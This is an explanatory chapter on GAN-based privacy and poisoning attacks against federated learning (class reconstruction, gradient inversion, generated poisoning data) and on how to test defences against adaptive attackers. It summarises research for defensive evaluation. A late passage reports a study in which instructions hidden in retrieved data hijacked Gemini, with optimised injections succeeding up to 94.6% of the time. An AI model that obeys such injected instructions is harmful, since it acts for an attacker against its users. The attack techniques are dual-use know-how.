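Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, object that learning what a class looks like is not necessarily a privacy violation, because any useful classifier reveals something about its classes. They argue that an attacker violates privacy only by learning more about the training records than about other members of the same class, and they see no evidence that the GAN attack does this. When they ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies gender, it produced a generic female face that did not reveal whose photographs the participants had used.

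On this view, the generated digits and faces resemble the training data because all handwritten 9s look alike and all photographs in a one-person class show the same person. Melis and colleagues add that the false label works by fitting the model's representation of a class to one participant's data, so the participant must have all the examples of that class. They know of no real deployment where one participant has them all.

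That condition seems less far-fetched for face recognition. If several offices trained a shared model on photographs of their staff, each office would hold all the photographs of its own employees, and another office could try to reconstruct their faces. The employees would hardly care that the result was a new picture rather than a copy. The objection is convincing for most other tasks. Hitaj and colleagues give the example of a generator that produces generic medical records, from which the attacker may learn nothing of interest.

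Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday propose a classification model designed to resist this GAN attack, but an insider can learn about other participants without a GAN. Melis and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise traces of a chosen property in the updates. While a shared model was learning to classify gender, their attack could detect that a particular person appeared in a batch of photographs, with an AUC of 0.9, even if half the batch showed other people. The attacker needs other photographs of that person to train the classifier.

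The attack became weaker as more participants joined. In two tests on photographs, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants, then declined as the number grew. When the server averaged the results of longer local training in groups of three to five participants, the attack detected two of the four people tested. In those tests, the person appeared in 80% of one participant's photographs, which favours the attacker.

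### Record-level and user-level protection

Both sides of the dispute agree that protecting single records is not enough against these attacks and that user-level differential privacy would work, at least in theory. User-level differential privacy compares datasets that differ in all of one participant's data instead of in one record.

| Level | The two datasets differ in | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
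|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One photograph | Inferring whether that photograph was in the training data | Learning what one participant's photographs have in common |
| User, or participant | All of one participant's photographs | Learning almost anything that depends on that participant's data | Learning what many participants' photographs have in common |

User-level protection usually starts by shortening any update that exceeds a fixed length. The server then adds enough noise to the sum to hide whether any one update was included. This noise does not grow with the number of participants, so the noise in the average shrinks as more of them take part.

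Suppose a model has a million parameters, each participant's update has a length of at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each parameter of the summed updates. The length of the noise is then about √1,000,000 = 1,000. Averaging over 30 participants reduces it to about 33, while the average of the real updates has a length of at most 1. With 3,000 participants, the noise is about 0.33, and the model may be able to learn.

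Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier with participant-level protection, but it did not converge with any number of participants up to 30. They believe that reasonable accuracy requires at least thousands of participants. A group of ten hospitals would be too small, though phone companies can meet that requirement.

Even with thousands of participants, a strong user-level guarantee would keep the shared model from learning to recognise anyone who appears in only one participant's photographs.

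### A server that attacks one participant

A malicious participant sees only combined updates and may not know whose data they have reconstructed. The server can see each participant's update if participants send them unencrypted. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses these individual updates to attack a chosen participant.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran the attack by Hitaj and colleagues on federated learning with 20 participants, where it failed to produce recognisable faces. They argue that averaging makes one participant's influence trivial. The attack had worked with 41 participants in the earlier system, possibly because they uploaded their changes in turn. But Wang and colleagues also report that the attack sharply reduced the shared model's accuracy and made it oscillate, which is hard to reconcile with a trivial influence.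 The attack may have failed partly because it damaged the model it needed as a discriminator.

Their own attack has three stages:

1. For each participant, the server searches for artificial pictures that would have produced the same update. These serve as a rough stand-in for the participant's data.
2. It trains a discriminator with the design of the shared model but three kinds of output: whether a picture is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim. The stand-ins train the third output, and an auxiliary collection of real pictures trains the first.
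3. It trains a generator to produce pictures that look real, belong to a chosen class and appear to come from the victim.

In the passive version, the server otherwise follows the rules. In the active version, it gives the victim a separate copy of the model and trains that copy on the victim's updates alone, which removes the other participants' influence.

In one test, ten participants each had 100 handwritten digits, and only the victim's were rotated. The generated digits were rotated too. In another, the victim had photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of the same people without glasses. The generator produced the two faces with glasses. This is better evidence of a privacy violation than generating a typical face would be, because the attack recovered features that distinguished the victim's pictures from others in the same class.

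The paper claims, but does not show, that the server can recover particular photographs. Its only numerical measure of picture quality was the inception score, which is higher for clear and varied pictures but does not compare them with the victim's own photographs. Real photographs scored 1.55, pictures from the passive attack 1.42, and pictures from the active attack 1.61, higher than the real ones.

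### Turning an update back into pictures

Gradient inversion tries to recover the particular images used to compute an update. This is possible because an input can sometimes be calculated almost directly from its gradient. For example, a neuron in the first layer may multiply each pixel x_i by a weight and add a constant, the bias. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight is δ × x_i and the gradient for the bias is δ, where δ measures how the neuron's output affects the loss. If the bias gradient is 0.2 and two weight gradients are 0.10 and 0.16, dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives pixel values of 0.5 and 0.8.

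Participants normally train on a batch of several pictures at a time. With two pictures, the same division gives (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂), which is a blend of both. The usual attack therefore searches for pictures x whose gradient is as close as possible to the gradient g that the participant sent:

x* = arg min over x of distance( ∇loss(x, y), g )

Finding the label y is often easy. For a single picture, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for a class is p − 1 if the class is correct and p if it is wrong, where p is the model's confidence in that class. Only the correct class has a negative value, and its sign is usually visible in the last layer's gradients.

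Different pictures can have the same gradient, which makes the picture harder to recover. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator to choose among them. The attack first searches for the latent vector whose picture best matches the gradient, then holds that vector fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters for each picture. This adjustment can produce pictures that the original generator could not.

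In the main test, the generator raised the average PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.78 to 15.58 decibels. That corresponds to about a third less squared error, but the typical error was still about 17% of the pixel range. The generator improved the results at every level of difficulty tested. With it, results for batches of 32 pictures were about as good as results for batches of four without it. The same was true when the participant sent only the largest 1% of the gradient's values. Strong noise reduced the generator's advantage, but would also slow training.

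The conditions favoured the attacker because the pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels, the network had not begun training, and the generator had been trained on pictures from the same collection as the private ones. When Jeon and colleagues attacked faces with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, searching its latent vectors failed completely. They also show that a server could learn a suitable generator from the gradients themselves, using four rounds of updates from 200 participants. This generator produced faces of 32 by 32 pixels. Because the server can learn a generator this way, a lack of auxiliary data may not protect participants for long.

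Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, use a generator against participants who deliberately degrade their gradients. Their attack applies the same treatment T to each candidate picture's gradient before comparing it with the one received:

z* = arg min over z of distance( T(∇loss(G(z), y)), g ) + λ × penalty(z)

The penalty discourages unusual latent vectors. The server can often work out T from what it receives. For example, if 90% of the values are zero, the participant probably removed the smallest 90%, so the attack does the same. Li and colleagues report that they recovered high-resolution pictures despite four kinds of defence, while earlier attacks failed. They caution that this result may not extend to other settings and datasets.

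*GIFD* (2023), which presents a later attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features, describes weaknesses in both methods. Jeon and colleagues' method takes a lot of memory and time because it adapts the generator to every picture. Li and colleagues' method searches only the latent vectors, so it produces a picture with similar content but not a pixel-by-pixel match.

As in attacks on a finished model, a realistic reconstructed face may be somebody else's. If the gradient reveals only that the person has dark hair, the generator fills in the rest from its own training data.

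### Gradient inversion in realistic training

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether a server that follows the rules could recover pictures from modern networks. They gave the attack the correct labels and improved its use of the statistics that some networks share during training. They still conclude that search-based inversion is improbable in modern, well-tuned systems, even if the participant trains on one picture at a time. They report that three other recent reviews also found the attacks much more constrained in realistic settings than early demonstrations implied.

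A failed attack can mean that the gradient contains too little information or that the search was poor. To distinguish these cases, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from a starting picture to the true one. At each step, they checked whether the gradients matched better than after a random step of the same size. If they did not, even a better search would have had nothing to guide it. The check also showed that, for one object detector, the quantity to be minimised changed by only about one part in ten billion along the path, so attacks with ordinary numerical precision failed because of rounding.

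In tests, all three object detectors resisted inversion in the normal training mode, but one became vulnerable when participants trained it with settings meant for use after training. A company therefore can't judge its risk from the type of model alone.

The risk also depends on how far training has progressed. According to *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, the threat lies mostly in the first few passes through the data. Jeon and colleagues' untrained network was therefore close to the best case for an attacker. A participant who joins late may be safer than one who joins at the start.

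Valadi and colleagues exclude generators trained on similar data, so the negative findings do not rule out the GAN-based attacks. They argue that a server in a privacy-sensitive project may not have such data. This is plausible for rare medical scans but not for faces, since anyone can download a face generator.

They also exclude attacks that calculate the pictures directly, arguing that these typically require the server to tamper with the model. However, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports a newer attack of this kind in which a server that only observes honest training can recover 94 to 100% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack needs one round and no GAN, and the server can confirm each recovery without having the original.

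If other researchers confirm this result, it is more serious than any result from the generator-based attacks. It applies when participants send the gradient of a single batch. In many systems, participants instead train for several steps and send the total change, which combines gradients from different batches, computed at different parameter values. A project can choose the second method, but it should test it against current attacks before relying on it.

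Such assessments already affect decisions. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose sensitive information, although the attack would not be easy. The project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, so research on images cannot show whether the authority was too cautious.

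### Poisoning with generated data

A participant can use the same access to damage the shared model. The false labels in Hitaj and colleagues' attack already do this to some extent, and the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured shows that this side effect can be large. To damage the model deliberately, an attacker can use a GAN to generate examples of another participant's class and give them a harmful label, such as 8 for pictures of 3s. The GAN is useful because the attacker may not have any real pictures of 3s.

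Data that do the most damage may also be the easiest to detect. Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) designed pGAN, a GAN whose generator trades damage to the classifier against detectability. One can write such a trade-off as

max over G of (1 − α) × damage(G) + α × realism(G)

Here damage is the classifier's loss after training on the generated data, and realism is how well those data pass for genuine ones. The attacker chooses α between 0 and 1. At 0, the generator is trained without regard to detection, and at 1, it is an ordinary GAN that is not trained to cause damage.

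The attacker's best choice of records depends on the defender's filter. In an invented example, each aggressive record that enters the training data lowers accuracy by 0.10 percentage points, and each subtler record lowers it by 0.04 points. The filter removes 90% of the aggressive records but only 20% of the subtler ones. Out of 100 records of each kind, 10 aggressive ones get through and lower accuracy by 1 point in total, while 80 subtler ones get through and lower it by 3.2 points. A defender should therefore not test a filter only on the most harmful data.

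In federated learning, the server does not see the training data, so realistic images do not in themselves help an attacker. The attacker can also edit the update directly. Generated data help only if training on them produces an update that resembles an honest participant's.

### How many participants are malicious

Averaging limits the effect of one honest-looking update, so the success of poisoning depends heavily on how many participants the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argue that production systems contain far fewer malicious participants than researchers assume in their papers. Valadi and colleagues report that Shejwalkar's team found several attacks reputed to be highly effective did much less damage under realistic conditions.

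In a hypothetical system where a million phones take part and the server picks 1,000 for each round, an attacker assumed to control 20% of the participants needs 200,000 phones. An attacker with 100 phones controls 0.01%, and one of them takes part about once every ten rounds. Honest participants then have many rounds in which to undo the damage.

The argument is much weaker for small groups. If ten hospitals train a model together and one has a corrupt employee, 10% of the participants are malicious in every round. Assuming such a share may be unrealistic for phones but reasonable for hospitals.

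Privacy attacks do not require control of a large share of the participants, since Hitaj and colleagues' attacker was a single participant. Random selection still limits such an attacker. In the example, one phone would take part in only about one in 1,000 rounds, so its owner would receive few intermediate versions of the model and could rarely insert false labels. An attacker at one of the ten hospitals would receive every version.

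### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Participants can hide their updates from the server with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two participants agree on a secret random number r. If their updates are 3 and 5, one sends 3 + r and the other sends 5 − r. The server can't recover either update from one message alone, but it can add the two messages to get 8.

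This blocks attacks that need one participant's update, including the passive attack by Wang and colleagues. It protects much less against insiders. Hitaj and colleagues believe it would not stop their attack, which uses only the shared model. Attacks by Melis and colleagues succeeded in some tests where the attacker saw only combined updates.

Robust aggregation protects against malicious participants by replacing the average with a calculation that extreme values cannot dominate. Suppose five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −50 for one parameter. The average is −9.2, so the last participant has reversed the direction of training. The median is 1.0. But to find the median, the server has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

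Encrypted aggregation protects participants from the server by hiding their updates. However, Wang and colleagues point out that it also stops the server from judging how useful each update is, so malicious participants can degrade the model. The defender therefore loses one way to observe attackers.

Inspecting updates does not fully prevent poisoning either. If each office has photographs of different employees, updates from honest participants will vary widely, and a malicious update that adds a false class may not stand out. A rule strict enough to remove it might also remove updates from an honest participant, such as a hospital with unusual patients.

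One compromise is to combine updates securely in small groups and compare the groups' sums. With 1,000 participants in 50 groups of 20, the server sees 50 sums and can take their median. A single malicious participant can spoil only one group's sum. However, each honest participant's update is hidden among 20 instead of 1,000, and a malicious server could fill the rest of a victim's group with participants it controls and expose the victim's update.

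Limiting the length of every update, as user-level protection does, helps against both kinds of attacker. It restricts how much anyone can change the model and, when noise is added, how much the model reveals about anyone. Under secure aggregation, though, the server cannot directly check that participants have obeyed the limit, and a malicious participant has no reason to obey it. The system needs a way to enforce the limit without revealing the updates.

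Secure aggregation is probably the better starting point for a very large group of phones, if Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that few participants are malicious. The group's size also makes user-level protection practical. A small group of hospitals has neither advantage, so it may have to rely more on contracts, audits and a server run by someone all the hospitals trust.

### Both sides of GAN-based attacks on shared training

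| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Learn what another participant's data look like or recover particular pictures (a privacy violation), or make the shared model fail (an integrity or availability violation). |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model's design, its labels and its parameters in the rounds where the attacker takes part. A server knows them in every round. |
| Attacker's access | A participant receives the shared model and sends updates. A server also sees individual updates, unless the participants hide them. |
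| Attacker's resources | One participant for Hitaj and colleagues' attack. Poisoning may need a substantial share of the participants. A server benefits from a generator trained on similar pictures. |
| Attacker's constraints | Averaging dilutes a participant's influence. The false-label attack works best if one participant holds a whole class of similar pictures. Inversion becomes harder with larger batches and later in training. |
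| Defender's goal | Train an accurate shared model without revealing any participant's data to the server or to other participants. |
| Defender's control | Participants control their own data and updates. The server's operator controls selection and aggregation. If the server is the attacker, only the participants can defend themselves. |
| Defender's observation | Individual updates with robust aggregation, but only their sum with secure aggregation. Never the participants' data. |
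| Defender's knowledge | Usually not which participants are malicious, or whether the server has a suitable generator. |
| Defender's costs | Noise that can prevent learning with a few dozen participants; computing for secure aggregation; the loss of unusual but honest updates with robust aggregation. |
| Defender's timing | Privacy protection has to be in place from the first round. The operator can remove a malicious participant later, but nobody can take back updates or versions of the model already sent. |

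## How to test a defence against an attacker who responds to it

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against one designed for it, as happened to Defense-GAN and to several defences against membership inference. Random testing seldom exposes such a weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so whoever tests a defence has to do so too.

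### The procedure

The steps below combine advice from Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli. Most of that advice concerns evasion, but the same order of steps also suits privacy attacks.

1. Fix the threat model, and state the claim so that a test could contradict it. "The model labels 90% of pictures correctly when an attacker who has its parameters changes each pixel by at most 3% of its range" is such a claim. "The model is robust" is not.
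2. Complete the defence. Anyone who changes it after seeing the results needs a new test, with attacks designed for the new version.
3. Let the attacker study the complete defence, including its code and, in a white-box test, its parameters.
4. Attack each input in several different ways and keep the worst result for each input.
5. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger attacks.
6. Report what the defence costs honest users, such as lower accuracy when nobody is attacking and, for a detector, the share of honest queries it rejects at each threshold.

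The defender may still have secrets in step 3. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and the attacker must not be able to work it out from the model's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

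Testers should base limits on the attacker on the threat model, not on convenience. Athalye and colleagues see no point in capping the attack at a few thousand steps of computation, since a real attacker could run the program for longer. A limit on queries is reasonable if the company hosts the model and can enforce it.

The attacker, in turn, has to stay within the limits of the claim, unlike Song and colleagues' attack on the certified classifiers.

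### The worst result for each input

Suppose a tester tries three attacks on five pictures. The results are invented, and "wrong" means the attack made the model mislabel the picture.

| Picture | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
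| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

A paper that reported only the most successful attack would give the model's accuracy as 60%. But an attacker with a copy of the model can try all three attacks on each picture and submit whichever one works, which leaves an accuracy of 20%. In symbols, if c(a, x) is 1 when the model labels picture x correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise, then

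average over x of [min over a of c(a, x)] ≤ min over a of [average over x of c(a, x)]

The left side is the one to report. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two sides are often close in practice, but the left side also makes defences easier to compare. Otherwise, one defence may look better against attack 1 and another against attack 2, so the reader cannot tell which to prefer.

The lower figure assumes that the attacker can test an attack before using it. An impostor who has no copy of the model and gets only one attempt has to choose an attack in advance, so 60% may be more accurate in that case.

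### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and Roli call their plots of accuracy against attack strength security evaluation curves. The table gives invented points from two of them.

| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 91% |
| 1% of its range | 78% | 84% |
| 2% | 46% | 73% |
| 4% | 9% | 45% |
| 8% | 0% | 11% |

Model A is more accurate on ordinary pictures, but model B is more accurate at every attack strength in the table. A may still be the better choice if attacks are rare and mistakes are easy to correct. To decide, the company needs to see the whole curve and have a rough idea of how strong its attackers are.

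Biggio and Roli give an example from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 objects. One version rejected pictures that were too unlike its training pictures. This helped against small changes to the pictures, though it caused some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. It did not help against larger changes, because the network's internal features for the altered pictures had become indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker wanted.

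They also warn against testing only with the smallest change that alters a label. Such a test measures how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker would more plausibly use the whole permitted change to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong label.

Attack strength can mean the size of a change, the number of corrupted records in a poisoning test, or the number of queries in an extraction test.

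### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

Most white-box attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the model's loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though deceptive inputs may be as common as before. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients when it follows from the way a defence is built, and describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no usable slope. Suppose it rounds a score to the nearest 0.1. Raising the score from 0.62 to 0.64 leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the measured slope is zero, although a slightly larger change would have raised it to 0.7.
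- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices, so a gradient calculated for one draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence performs a long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control along the way.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers claimed that they resisted white-box attacks. The study excluded defences with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the study's attacks circumvented six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict their developers' claims.

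One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

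The developers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. It reduced accuracy only to 80%, while deceptive pictures made for a different model reduced it to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can always ignore the extra knowledge.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

In 2017, almost no developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether these defences were robust.

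The researchers chose thirteen defences that had passed peer review at ICLR or one of two similar conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They made the selection before attacking any of the defences and reported every result. Almost all the developers had already run adaptive attacks on their own defences.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply. The thirteen are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But the result does show that peer review and an adaptive test by the developers, even together, are weak evidence that a defence is robust.

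Three of the cases failed for quite different reasons:

- k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, which makes the scores jump when a picture changes slightly. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under attack on CIFAR-10. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different versions of each picture smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.
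- A detector compared a model's scores before and after adding noise to a picture, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Their attacks made the model unusually confident in the wrong label, which helped to give the pictures away. An attack that aimed for ordinary-looking scores always fooled the model, and the detector caught none of it.
- A classifier built from generative models used so much randomness that it mislabelled even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time. At 5%, someone who simply submits the same picture 14 times has a better than even chance of a wrong answer.

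In the second case, more computation would not have helped the developers, because they had optimised their attack for the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and the researchers conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They do not claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

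Language models show a similar pattern. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that hide malicious instructions in retrieved data. A fixed set of these instructions succeeded 92% of the time against one version of Google's Gemini and 18% of the time against the next, but attacks optimised against the newer version succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

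### Signs of a faulty test

A reader can often recognise a failed attack by signs in the published results alone. Most of these signs come from work by Athalye and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues.

- An adaptive attack does no better than one designed without knowledge of the defence. Shi and colleagues found that their adaptive attack did worse in 8 of 24 comparisons, and suspect that the defences had made the search harder without making the model safer.
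- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many.
- Random changes fool the model where a gradient attack failed.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays above chance however large the changes are. An attacker who can move every pixel by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, so no model can do better than guess.
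- Doubling the number of steps still improves the attack, which means that the tester stopped too early.
- The attack also fails when the tester switches the defence off, or fixes its random choices.

The first sign needs judgement. A model defended only by adversarial training has no extra component to exploit, so a standard white-box attack may already be close to the best adaptive one.

A test can also be faulty without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the published results for the noise-based detector. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences do not.

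A mathematical proof would remove this doubt, but only for the inputs and changes it covers. It may also require accepting a weaker model. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), certified defences were not yet as robust as adversarial training.

### Letting both sides adapt

The procedure so far tests a defence that stays the same while the attacker studies it. A company that hosts its model can also change the defence in response. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study this longer contest with a framework they call Adversarial Markov Games. In a Markov game, each move changes the situation that the players face next. Here the two sides meet only through queries:

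1. The attacker sends a picture.
2. The defender, who sees only the picture, returns either the most likely label or the second most likely one.
3. With a probability of one half, the next picture comes from an honest user. Otherwise the attacker, who has seen the last label, sends another.

Both sides learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The attacker's reward rises as the deceptive picture gets closer to the original. The defender's reward rises when it intercepts the attacker's queries and falls when it intercepts honest ones. The attacker adjusts the settings of an existing attack that needs only labels, while the defender adjusts how closely a query must resemble the last known attack query to count as part of the same attack.

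In most rounds of training, one side keeps its strategy fixed while the other learns the best response to it, and then they swap.

The next table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 against a model without adversarial training. BAGS is a random search, and HSJA follows the boundary between two labels. OARS is an earlier attack designed to adapt to defences like Blacklight. An attack succeeds if it produces a picture with the intended wrong label within a set distance of the original, using at most 5,000 queries.

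| Attacker | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learned settings | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Learned settings | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |
| Standard settings | Researchers' own, untrained | 0% | 7% |
| Learned settings | Researchers' own, untrained | 93% | 85% |
| Learned settings | Researchers' own, trained and then fixed | 30% | 2% |
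| Both sides learning, best case for the attacker | Researchers' own | 5% | 23% |
| Both sides learning, best case for the defender | Researchers' own | 0% | 1% |

Anyone who tested Blacklight only against the standard version of BAGS would have concluded that the defence worked perfectly. But BAGS looked almost harmless with its standard settings even when there was no defence. The comparison with OARS is less fair, because OARS relies on knowing when the defence has rejected a query, and the defences in these tests never revealed that. On handwritten digits, the learned attacks beat Blacklight less often, 17% of the time for BAGS and 52% for HSJA.

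Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defences are necessary but insufficient. The evidence that they are insufficient is strong, since two defences that stopped nearly all the standard attacks failed against most of the learned ones. A defence that never changes gives the attacker something stable to learn from.

The evidence that an active defence is necessary is mixed. On CIFAR-10, HSJA succeeded every time against a model that had adversarial training but no active defence. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced HSJA's success rate from 73% to 30%, which may be enough for some purposes.

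They also write that real attackers "will compute gradients after all", in reply to researchers who doubt this. The experiments show that an attacker who sees only labels can use gradients to improve an attack, but not that anybody does so outside a laboratory.

The experiments give only limited evidence about a real service. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The datasets contain small pictures in ten classes, only one attacker is active at a time, and that attacker always wants one particular wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label. The pictures kept getting closer to the originals beyond 5,000 queries, so an attacker who made more queries would probably do better. The gap between the last two rows also shows how much the results depend on the training run, since two learners are not guaranteed to settle on a stable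 result.

Even a small drop in accuracy may matter to honest users. At worst, the defences lowered accuracy on honest queries from 91.69% to 91.37%. For a service with a million honest queries a day, the same loss would mean about 3,200 extra wrong answers a day, compared with the 100 wrong rejections that the face recognition company can accept. The loss might be lower in normal use, because half the queries in the experiment came from an attacker, or higher for an office camera, because its successive frames are much alike.

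### A checklist for papers on GAN-based attacks and defences

For any paper:

- What counts as success, and who or what judged it?
- What does the attacker know, and how many queries can they send?
- Where do the auxiliary data come from, and could an outsider get them?
- Can the defender see queries and change answers, or has the model already left their hands?

For an attack:

- Does the GAN help? Look for a comparison with a simpler method that had the same data and the same budget, such as sending ordinary pictures to the model or finding the nearest generated sample.
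- Do the generated inputs work outside the experiment?
- Does the cost include training the GAN and finding good settings, as well as the queries?
- For membership inference, how many members does the attack find at a very low false positive rate, and what happens to the most unusual records?

For a defence:

- Did somebody attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it, and does the paper describe what they tried and why it failed?
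- Was the only opponent a discriminator that the defender trained?
- Does the paper give the worst result for each input, and a curve that continues until the attack succeeds?
- Does it compare itself with earlier defences as later researchers measured them? If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a better attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want new papers to use the 80%.
- How many honest users does it inconvenience, measured on traffic like the defender's own?
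- Can others get the code and the trained model? When researchers re-tested the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.
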